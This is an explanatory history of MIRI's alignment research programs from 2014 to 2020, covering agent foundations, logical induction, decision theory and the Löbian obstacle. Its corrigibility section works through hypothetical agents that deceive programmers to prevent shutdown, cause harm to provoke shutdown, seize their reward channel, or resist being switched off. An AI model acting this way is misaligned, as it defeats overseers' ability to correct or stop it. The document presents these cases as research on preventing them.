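# How MIRI judged and gave up its own alignment research programs, 2014 to 2020

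## MIRI and its three research programs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. Between 2014 and 2020 it ran three technical research programs on making such systems safe: a theoretical one it called agent foundations, an agenda on machine learning, and a set of engineering-heavy directions whose content it has mostly kept private. MIRI dropped the machine learning agenda within about a year. In December 2020 it said that the undisclosed directions had largely failed. Agent foundations research continued after that. The programs overlapped in time and shared some of the same people, so readers can easily mistake the end of one for the end of all three.

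### From advocacy to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to keeping such a system friendly to people. For years afterwards it mainly did advocacy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that reviewed MIRI in 2016, says that in this period the institute wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

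That changed over the winter of 2012–13. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January and spoke of "a singular focus on research", since it had also handed its courses in rational thinking to a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality. In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) explained that it would do less outreach because it doubted that more would add much, and because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the work with a prestige MIRI could not match.

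In the same post, MIRI explained why its research would be mathematical. It divided its subject into "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state precisely, and "math problems", which could already be stated that way. It put the mathematics first, partly because good philosophical work was hard to get by paying for it, and partly because a mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a well-stated problem, whatever their views on AI risk. As evidence, MIRI mentioned that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on the institute's blog. The method was also cheap, since MIRI planned small workshops at about $5,000 each and preferred them to hiring until it knew better what worked. By its own count in *2013 in Review*, MIRI made public roughly as much technical research that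 year as in all earlier years combined.

This early wish for an outside audience did not last. By November 2018 MIRI had decided to keep most new results internal, and Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that explaining the institute's thinking to others was no longer a priority.

### The people

Yudkowsky remained a senior researcher and a board member throughout. Soares became executive director at the start of June 2015, according to *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, and held the post until after 2020. He had already written the agent foundations agenda with Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher whose ideas later also contributed to the undisclosed work. Jessica Taylor was the first author of the machine learning agenda. Scott Garrabrant joined between 2015 and 2016 and became the research lead for agent foundations. Malo Bourgon ran operations, and the tax filings from 2016 list him as chief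 operating officer and treasurer. He later became chief executive.

In autumn 2016 MIRI employed seven technical researchers, not counting Soares, whose main job was administrative. Three years later MIRI (2019) expected its research team to reach 20 by February 2020. When MIRI judged a program, a small group of people was therefore judging its own work or that of colleagues.

### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. How soon it would arrive mattered a great deal to MIRI's planning. In 2016 Soares gave a range of 15 to 150 years. In April 2017 MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff had come to think the shorter forecasts more likely.

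Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set a stricter standard in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, calling a smarter-than-human system "aligned" only if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The machine learning agenda, by Taylor and three colleagues (2016), gives two reasons alignment is difficult, both taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Human values are very hard to pin down, so the objective given to a machine may not match them. And a capable enough machine will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources whatever its objective, because both help it succeed.

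Machine learning is the practice of having a computer find its own rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Most of the systems that impressed MIRI in these years were neural networks, large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent is the usual way to set those numbers. The computer runs the network on some examples and measures the error. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the parameter a little in the helpful direction:

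new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

Repeating this a very large number of times yields parameters that score well. MIRI was worried that nobody needs to understand why they do. Soares compared training to evolution, which selected for spreading genes and produced people who use birth control. A network trained hard toward one target might likewise end up pursuing another.

The three programs treated this technique differently. In agent foundations, MIRI studied what good reasoning would look like in principle, for almost any advanced system. In the machine learning agenda, it assumed that methods like those already in use would lead to AGI and studied how to make the result safe. In the undisclosed directions, it looked for an alternative to gradient descent.

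### The programs in order

- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein publish the agent foundations agenda.
- About 2015: Fallenstein begins the work from which the undisclosed directions will grow.
- May 2016: MIRI (2016) announces the machine learning agenda. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half the team, plan to give it most of their time for at least a year.
- Early 2017: MIRI starts on the undisclosed directions in earnest and publishes less and less of what it finds.
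- July 2017: the newsletter from MIRI (2017) reports that Taylor and LaVictoire have left and that research priorities have "shifted somewhat". Four new full-time researchers have joined.
- November 2018: Soares describes the undisclosed directions in outline and announces that results will be "nondisclosed-by-default", that is, internal unless MIRI explicitly decides to release them.
- December 2019: Soares reports steady progress on the undisclosed directions, slower than expected.
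- December 2020: MIRI (2020) publishes his verdict that the project has "largely failed".

MIRI said little about the end of the machine learning agenda. In its review of 2017, not published until the end of 2018, MIRI (2018) described "a reduction in our focus" and explained that the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than the other agendas, though it still called the problems highly important. By then, the researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms. The undisclosed directions ended less cleanly than the word "failed" suggests, since some staff left and others stayed to try to rescue them. In its December 2020 announcement, MIRI described new theoretical work on agent foundations by Garrabrant and by Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, as the most interesting research it had made public that year.

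### What it cost

MIRI's spending gives a sense of the scale of its work. MIRI gave spending figures to its donors and reported its expenses in tax filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects.

| Year | MIRI's own figure | Expenses in the tax filing |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $950,000 | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | about $1.75 million | $1,764,736 |
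| 2017 | just below $2.1 million | $2,123,167 |
| 2018 | just over $3.75 million | $3,660,550 |
| 2019 | around $6 million | $6,050,067 |
| 2020 | slightly above $7.4 million (expected) | $7,715,556 |

The small gaps come from accounting rules and an early estimate. In its review of 2018, MIRI noted that accountants treat office renovation as an asset that loses value over several years, so the 2018 filing leaves out money MIRI had already paid. The 2020 figure in the middle column is an estimate from December 2020.

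According to its filings, MIRI's yearly spending grew about eightfold over the period and totaled about $23.9 million. About $19.5 million of that was spent in 2017–2020, the years of the undisclosed directions. MIRI sorted its costs by type (staff, program activities, office and so on) rather than by line of research, so the filings don't separate out spending on those directions. The $19.5 million also covers agent foundations, recruiting workshops, about $300,000 for a new office in 2018 and the cost of moving staff out of the city during the pandemic. But MIRI did plan to grow as part of the new directions, which could use good engineers, while agent foundations needed a rare sort of mathematician. It set out to hire about ten researchers in two years.

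This was possible because MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42 percent of the money came in cryptocurrency, during that year's boom. Open Philanthropy's support also grew, from $500,000 in 2016 to $4.38 million in 2020. So a lack of money was probably not what held back the undisclosed work, at least after 2017.

### Four ways to fail

To say that a research program failed can mean several things, and with MIRI the differences matter.

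Its problems may remain unsolved. Soares once set MIRI a test of this kind, which was to develop a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, a goal he called very ambitious. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that stands outside the world it acts on. Naturalizing it would mean giving an equally exact account of an agent that is part of its world. Anyone could check, at least roughly, whether the researchers had met that goal.

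Researchers can also solve a program's problems and find that the solutions do not help. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had this worry about agent foundations in 2016. They generally did not think that solving the problems on the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from advanced AI, and they thought the work especially unlikely to be useful if such AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the branch of machine learning built on large neural networks.

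MIRI believed that alignment research had to succeed before anyone built AGI, so a program could make real progress every year and still be worth abandoning. Soares gave this as part of the reason for his verdict in 2020. He thought the work was going too slowly, given how near AGI might be and how hard the problem looked. This judgment depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since the same rate of progress might have been good enough if AGI were 150 years off.

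Finally, the people doing the work may lose interest or hope, which is only indirect evidence about the research. Soares said the undisclosed directions had failed in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

The distinctions bear on MIRI more than on most research groups because it has so readily criticized other people's plans. When MIRI announced in December 2020 that it was giving up on the undisclosed directions, it also said that its leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals they had seen, and that disappointment with their own work had not softened this view. This raises the question of how MIRI judged its own programs, and whether it held them to the standards it applied to others.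 The evidence is better for agent foundations, where there are published papers, yearly scores that MIRI gave its own public results, and reviews by outsiders. For the undisclosed directions there is little beyond what Soares and his colleagues chose to say. MIRI foresaw this difficulty in 2018, when it listed among the drawbacks of its new policy that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support.

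## What the 2014 agent foundations agenda set out to solve

The agent foundations agenda, a short technical report by Soares and Fallenstein, starts from three questions about a machine smarter than its makers: how to build it so that it reliably pursues whatever goals they give it, how to specify goals that are actually beneficial, and how to ensure that it helps them correct the mistakes they will make. The first question offered the most problems that researchers could already work on, so it takes up four of the agenda's six topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The other two topics are value specification and error tolerance. For all six, a system's makers had to understand in formal terms why they could be confident in it, even if it already seemed to work.

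### Why testing would not be enough

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the limits of testing with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. The experiment used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best, to evolve an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal). One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. A machine smarter than people would have far more such options, including many that nobody would think to test, and one failure could be catastrophic.

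The 2014 agenda defines a formal understanding as having two parts: an exact statement of the problem the system should solve, and an explanation of why a particular practical system can be expected to solve it. The agenda is about the statement, since the explanation has to wait until somebody has a working design.

Soares and Fallenstein hoped to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could run on gears because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he said, neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply is determined in this way, so no mere mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play it perfectly.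 The machine builds a tree of possible games by listing every legal move, every reply to each move and so on to the end of the game. Then it works backward from the finished games, assuming that each side always picks the branch that is best for it. The full tree is far too big to build, but practical chess programs explore part of it and estimate the rest, and someone who knows the ideal procedure knows what those estimates are supposed to approximate.

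The analogy is a good argument for having such a foundation, but a weaker one for building it first. MIRI conceded that in many fields the application came before the theory, but argued that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can cost lives. It did not expect those insights to come first by default. People might build a smarter-than-human system out of rules of thumb without understanding why it worked, and MIRI thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it.

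### How they chose the problems

Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused and unsafe to delegate to machines.

MIRI called a problem tractable if it was concrete enough for someone to make progress on it right away, without a working design for an advanced AI. It looked for difficulties that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, so that the results would be useful whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred. MIRI also wanted uncrowded problems, so it left out program verification, the practice of proving that software meets its specification. It considered this work crucial, but many people were already doing it.

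MIRI expected AI systems to take over much of the research eventually, but thought some problems were unsafe to delegate. An automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor at first, but it could not safely be trusted to solve error tolerance if it had incentives to deceive its programmers. MIRI also thought it risky to hand over a task before knowing exactly what the task was. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal reasoning, while someone who doesn't can only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one.

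A focused problem is one whose solution helps to align AI systems in particular, not just to make them more capable. The agenda meets this criterion least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people saw decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI research, and that progress on them might make intelligent systems easier to design, but argued that it would help much more with designing aligned ones. When a questioner raised the issue in June 2015, Soares said a good theory of logical uncertainty was quite likely to bring AGI closer, but he preferred ten years of building on solid foundations to twenty years made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". That preference makes sense only if the people who build AGI use the foundations.

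### Realistic world-models

The agenda's first topic is how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Two well-known theories give an ideal answer for an agent outside its world. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) explains both theories and then shows where they fail.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method of prediction. A predictor receives a stream of ones and zeros and has to guess the next one. It considers every computer program that could be producing the stream, and gives short programs more weight than long ones:

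weight of a program = 2^−(length in bits)

Suppose one program is 3 bits long and prints 1 forever, while another is 5 bits long and alternates between 1 and 0. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. If the stream begins with a 1, both programs match it, and the shorter one counts four times as much in the next prediction. If a 0 follows, the predictor discards the shorter program. Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge on the true probabilities for any stream from a computable source.

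AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. On each turn the agent receives an observation that includes a reward. In Soares's simplified account, it then calculates the average reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, across the programs not yet ruled out, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

No computer could run Solomonoff induction or AIXI, but Shannon's full game tree is impractical too. The objection to both methods is instead that they treat the agent as separate from the world, connected to it only by observations and, in AIXI's case, actions. Solomonoff's predictor works because it is larger than its environment. It considers every possible program, including the one that generates the environment, which an agent inside the world cannot do.

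Soares shows that limiting the method's running time does not help either. If the predictor considers only programs that run for at most *t* steps per turn, it must itself run for more than *t* steps to consider them all. The world that contains it must then also run for more than *t* steps, so the predictor does not consider the real world and gives zero probability to its own existence.

He also describes a game in which thinking has physical effects. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can either take one or try to crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, which produces heat, and a thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. To play well, the agent has to know that its own computing produces heat, but in AIXI's model an agent affects the world only through its outputs.

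Soares called the missing theory naturalized induction and said it would need three things: a definition of the set of possible worlds that contain a given algorithm, a way to score predictions when the world can alter the agent's insides or the agent can build itself new sensors, and a measure of simplicity to replace program length. A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, an essay on this problem, questioned the need for such a theory, suggesting that a fixed preprocessor could turn whatever the senses pick up into digital input and a suitable decision theory could handle the rest. The commenter also wondered whether solving the whole list of problems would already get one most of the way to AGI.

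Another difficulty was specifying goals. AIXI maximizes the rewards it observes, so a very capable version would probably do best by seizing control of the channel that delivers them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to score agents on what happens in the world instead, which requires connecting a goal to things in the agent's model. Soares gave the example of a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, where its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Later the machine learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons and neutrons but nothing labeled carbon. It should infer that the programmers meant nuclei with six protons, rather than search the universe for "true carbon". The agenda calls this the ontology identification problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of such obstacles, adds that an agent inside the world is made of parts,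 which can work against each other.

### Decision theory

Even with a perfect model of the world, an agent needs a way to choose what to do. An obvious way is to predict what would happen after each available action and take the one with the best result. This requires the agent to reason about actions it will not take, because a computer program in a given state will take exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein argued that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to do this.

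MIRI's example is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player might get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats whatever it cannot physically affect as fixed, including its copy's choice. Defecting earns it 3 points instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, so it defects. The copy runs the same program and defects too, so each gets 1 point when both could have had 2.

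The trouble is that the calculation includes cases that cannot occur. Two identical programs with identical inputs must give the same output, so one can never cooperate while the other defects. No physical influence connects them, but logic does. (Many philosophers who favor causal decision theory would still defend defection, on the grounds that the agent's choice does nothing to change the copy's.)

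A rule that exact copies act alike is easy to add, but Soares and Fallenstein asked what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or match the agent's choice only 98 percent of the time. They expected real systems to face such cases, since others would often act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of what the system would do. A general answer would need a theory of "logical counterfactuals", an account of what else would be true if a given program produced an output that it does not produce. One encouraging lead was Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which did better than causal reasoning. Another was a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that read each other's source code. Some of these programs cooperated in a single round of the dilemma, and no opponent could exploit them.

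### Logical uncertainty

An agent smaller than its world cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, and neither can an agent trying to predict what another program will do. Ordinary probability theory does not account for this limit. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory handles uncertainty about which machine is in the box well. But it assumes that anyone who knows the machine's design also knows where the ball will come out, while a real reasoner could know the full design and still be unsure.

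The agenda divides the problem into two parts. The first is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements consistently. The standard answer spreads probability over every complete and contradiction-free set of mathematical beliefs, but nobody can check a whole set for contradictions. Soares and Fallenstein suggested letting a limited reasoner consider any set that looks consistent so far and drop it as soon as it finds a contradiction. The second part is which probabilities to start from. Hutter and colleagues had defined a set of starting probabilities with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had since proved that no computation can even approximate it. Part of the difficulty was that researchers did not yet know which properties the starting probabilities should have, or which they could have.

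### Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle

A system that improves itself, or designs a successor, has to judge something more intelligent than it is. It cannot do so by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would not be smarter. The agenda calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and calls reasoning within this limit Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein argue that engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that an artificial general running an entire war would come up with strategies nobody had listed beforehand.

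MIRI's researchers began with formal logic because people already rely on formal proof when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a simple design. One component, which nobody has to trust, suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. Another component checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

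Now suppose that the suggested action is to switch on a successor of the same design. The agent does not know what the successor will do, except that it too will depart from its default only when it has a proof. So the agent must establish that any action the successor proves to be good really is good. A person would probably argue that their own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is too because it reasons the same way.

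Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this argument out. Let T be a consistently defined set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let Prov(S) be the claim that T proves the statement S. Then:

If T proves "Prov(S) → S", then T proves S.

Unless T can prove S outright, it cannot prove that its own proof of S would be reliable. This has consequences for an agent considering a successor.

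1. Agent and successor both use T.
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs T to prove "Prov(S) → S" for every claim S on which the successor might act.
3. By Löb's theorem, T then proves all of those claims, true or false.
4. The claims have the form "this action is at least as good as the default". So T proves that every possible action, however disastrous, is at least as good as the default.
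5. If T proves only true things, it therefore cannot supply what step 2 requires. The agent has no way to approve the successor by this argument, even if the successor is an exact duplicate.

If the agent trusted its successor on every subject, S could be any statement, so T would even prove that 0 = 1.

A stronger system can vouch for a weaker one, however. Let T0 be the usual axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and let T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1. An agent that starts with T2 can approve a successor, but only a weaker one:

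| Generation | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2 | One that uses T1 |
| 2 | T1 | One that uses T0 |
| 3 | T0 | None, by this argument |

Fallenstein and Soares start their own chain at T7, which permits seven rewrites. Starting higher would permit more, but the chain would still end. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, although the goal was to build something smarter.

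Simply giving the agent more trust in its later selves leads to a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found a good argument that a later self will. The goal seems safe either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies on every later turn, so the agent never presses the button. A good solution must give the agent enough trust to change itself but not so much that it puts off its task forever. The most promising lead they report is an endless series of proof systems, each of which can trust the next about a restricted kind of claim that the agent can check up to any given time, such as "Up to this time, the AI does not destroy the world."

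It is debatable how much of this matters outside formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares admitted that it was unrealistic for an agent to reason about the world by proof, but they expected advanced systems to use proofs when checking their own code and similar problems to come up in other frameworks. The procrastination paradox did reappear, in almost the same form, in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities instead of proofs. The Löbian obstacle looks more tied to the proof-based model. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that it does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, and they credit this point to a note Stuart Armstrong wrote in 2013, before the agenda. Avoiding the obstacle did not settle when an agent should trust its successors. Armstrong offered no positive result, and Demski and his coauthors were still sketching basic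 ones in 2025.

### Error tolerance and the shutdown problem

The topics so far concern an agent that pursues its goals well. If the goals are wrong, pursuing them well makes matters worse, because a capable agent will tend to protect its goals and its existence. Even if it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still has a reason to stop them from changing the one it has. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite such incentives. They considered a failure to produce corrigible agents "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology".

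"Corrigibility" studies a simplified case called the shutdown problem. The task is to write a set of preferences for an agent with an off button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should do its normal work.

A natural approach is to reward the agent for its normal work until someone presses the button, and for shutting down after that. The difficulty is choosing the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose normal work earns 10 points, shutting down earns 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. If the agent leaves them alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. Suppose it can also deceive them, which lowers the chance of a press to 10 percent but reduces the reward for normal work to 9 points. It can then expect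 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points, so it has an incentive to deceive them.

Raising the reward for shutting down to 50 reverses the incentive. Leaving the programmers alone is now worth 30 points, while giving up 1 point to raise the chance of a press to 90 percent is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.9. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do harm on purpose to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. They proved that any manipulation of this kind becomes worthwhile if the shutdown reward is low enough (for preventing a press) or high enough (for causing one).

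In this example a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, because leaving the programmers alone is then worth 10 points and the two manipulations are worth 9.1 and 9.9. Armstrong had developed utility indifference, a more general technique for keeping an agent neutral about the button. But a neutral agent has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, and Soares mentions that Fallenstein found a way to blackmail an agent of Armstrong's design. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

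"Corrigibility" also rejects simply penalizing deception, manipulation and tampering with the shutdown button, because a penalty leaves the underlying incentive in place. The agent still gains if the programmers leave its goal alone, so it has reason to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside the definition of deception. The paper argues that it is a mistake to build a machine that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if the search fails. It also argues that making the agent uncertain about its goal would not solve the problem. Its example is an agent whose task is to maximize people's inner satisfaction and to learn from them what that consists of. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

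These arguments are convincing for a machine that maximizes a score and can find ways around a rule, but they don't show how often a less single-minded system would behave this way. *The Shutdown Problem*, a later paper, proves more theorems about the difficulty and proposes relaxing one of the assumptions by giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it leaves some pairs of options unranked.

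One more problem the agenda lists under error tolerance is how to build an agent that has little effect on the world. Soares and Fallenstein observed that a computer cannot follow an instruction not to affect anything physical, since its memory is physical.

### Value specification

A reliable agent that accepts correction still needs a worthwhile goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine that is given the task of curing cancer and steals resources and kidnaps people for its experiments. Understanding what its makers had intended would not stop it, just as understanding evolution does not stop people from using birth control.

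Since nobody can write down everything people care about, the agenda proposes that machines learn it from examples, as programs learn to recognize cats. But a machine can learn the wrong rule from its examples. If programmers label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. A machine that learned this rule might fill the world with smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted methods by which a system could identify questions its examples leave unanswered and ask the ones that matter, such as whether the smiling figures are really human, rather than whether there is a breeze.

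The 2014 agenda also listed other open problems, such as how to infer someone's preferences from a model of that person, and what to do when people themselves are unsure what is right. It left the latter mostly to philosophers.

### What would have counted as success

The agenda contains no deadlines, but in June 2015 someone asked Soares what MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years. He most wanted a "fully naturalized AIXI", meaning a solid theoretical understanding of how to build a friendly AI by brute force, given unlimited computing power. He said he did not yet know how to write even a program that would reliably turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, however large the computer. He called five years "pretty wildly optimistic" for a naturalized AIXI and said he would be thrilled with concrete progress in any one of the agenda's topics. In the autumn of 2016 he again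 gave the naturalized AIXI as a benchmark for 2020.

That October he also restated the more modest hope. In a question-and-answer session by MIRI (2016), he said he had wanted serious progress within five years on any of these five problems:

- reasoning under logical uncertainty that becomes reliable in the long run
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of preferences
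- learning about an environment from inside it
- working out what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about the behavior of smarter reasoners

All five problems come from the part of the agenda about reliable agents. Corrigibility and learning human values are not among them, although Soares had said in 2015 that MIRI was dividing its time between all three parts. By October 2016 he already considered the modest hope fulfilled, because he counted a new result, logical induction, as serious progress on two of the five problems and perhaps a third.

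A naturalized AIXI would have required answers about decision theory, logical uncertainty and, in Soares's words, "a whole host of other problems", so MIRI could make serious progress on one of them and still be nowhere near a naturalized AIXI. Whether progress is "serious" is also much more a matter of opinion than whether a naturalized AIXI has been achieved, and here the opinion came from the head of MIRI itself.

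MIRI aimed to help make the first generally intelligent systems "alignable", which Soares explained in 2016 as understood well enough that people could align them. Neither target was an aligned AI system, and Soares expected the wider research community to be better suited to the remaining work. He had also said in 2015 that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI. MIRI explained that it used proofs mainly to rule out bad ideas, and it did not plan to prove that a finished system was safe. It said the main challenges seemed to be "ones of design rather than verification".

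Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that the work might come to nothing. They expected some progress on the problems soon but were less sure that anyone could solve them completely, and they accepted that by starting so early they might be working on the wrong things. Soares later described three ways the theory could turn out not to matter: somebody else might complete it first, which he would count as a win; MIRI might fail to finish it in time; or people might find that they could build a safe AGI without understanding why it worked, which he did not think likely enough "to bet the universe on".

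## What agent foundations research produced

The best-known result of the agent foundations program is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has had time to check them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published it in *Logical Induction* in September 2016. MIRI's researchers also designed programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other, found a way for idealized agents to reason about equally capable agents, and made some progress on agents that trust their successors. All of this is mathematics about idealized reasoners, and none of it was ready for use in a real AI system.

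### Probabilities as prices

MIRI had objected in its agenda that ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, the theory requires a perfect reasoner to be as confident of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers have known of this problem since at least 1950, and people have proposed many conditions that a more realistic reasoner should meet. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them. They designed their method to meet just two: a computer can carry it out, and nobody can easily make money by betting against it. They then showed that ten of the other conditions followed from these two.

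A standard argument for probability theory is that anyone who breaks its rules will accept some combination of bets that is certain to lose. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can win money from the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore considered only bettors with limited computing power.

"Logical Induction" describes a market in which every mathematical sentence has a price between $0 and $1 each day, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. The price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. A slow theorem prover publishes results over time. By day *n*, for example, it might have published everything it can prove in at most *n* characters. Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and place orders to buy or sell. A trader is "efficiently computable"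 if the time it takes to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The definition of exploitation has to cover shares whose value nobody knows yet. So it values a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", meaning every way of labeling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has published so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all plausible worlds:

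- its net worth never falls below some fixed amount, such as −$50, and
- its net worth has no upper limit.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, which means roughly that no such trader with a finite tolerance for risk can earn unlimited profits (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper). MIRI reported that Andrew Critch, one of the five authors, described the result as "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics".

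Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the prover takes 100 days to prove it. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $50 by then, so it never risks more than $50. Once the proof is out, every share is worth $1 and the trader makes 50 cents a day forever, so the market is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the prover proves that at least one of two claims is true but can never prove which. If a share of one costs 20 cents and a share of the other costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and together they are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world. The trader can do this without an opinion about either claim, because the two prices add up to less than $1.

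### A distant digit of pi

The claim that a particular distant digit of pi is a 7 is either true or false, but a reasoner who can't compute the digit in time should presumably give the claim a probability of about 10 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to do this.

"Logical Induction" uses a series of such claims, one for each day, that the digit at a certain position is a 7. The positions grow so fast that the fourth is already far too large to write out, so the prover will always be far behind. If the market keeps pricing these claims at 6 cents, a trader can buy a share whenever the price is below 8 cents, then wait for the prover to work out that digit before buying another. After 1,000 purchases it has spent $60. If about one digit in ten is a 7, around 100 of the shares pay out $1 each, for a profit of about $40. After 10,000 purchases the profit is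 about $400. The proportion of sevens settles down over time, so the trader can lose only a limited amount to an unlucky start. Because its losses are limited and its profits grow without limit, it exploits the market.

If the price is too high, say 15 cents, another trader can sell 1,000 shares for $150 and pay out about $100. The same argument works for any fixed gap from 10 cents, however small, so in a logical inductor the price of the day's claim must approach 10 cents. Each claim's price moves to $0 or $1 later, when the prover reaches that digit.

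The result assumes that sevens turn up one time in ten at these positions in pi, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a group of positions where they are more or less common. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect the pattern instead.

### Getting ahead of the proofs

A logical inductor can also learn to assign high probability to provable claims long before anyone proves them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves the claim for a single input, but the runs take longer for later inputs. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor gives the claim about input *n* a probability close to 1 by day *n*, however long that run would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy,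 who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the ones he couldn't yet check.

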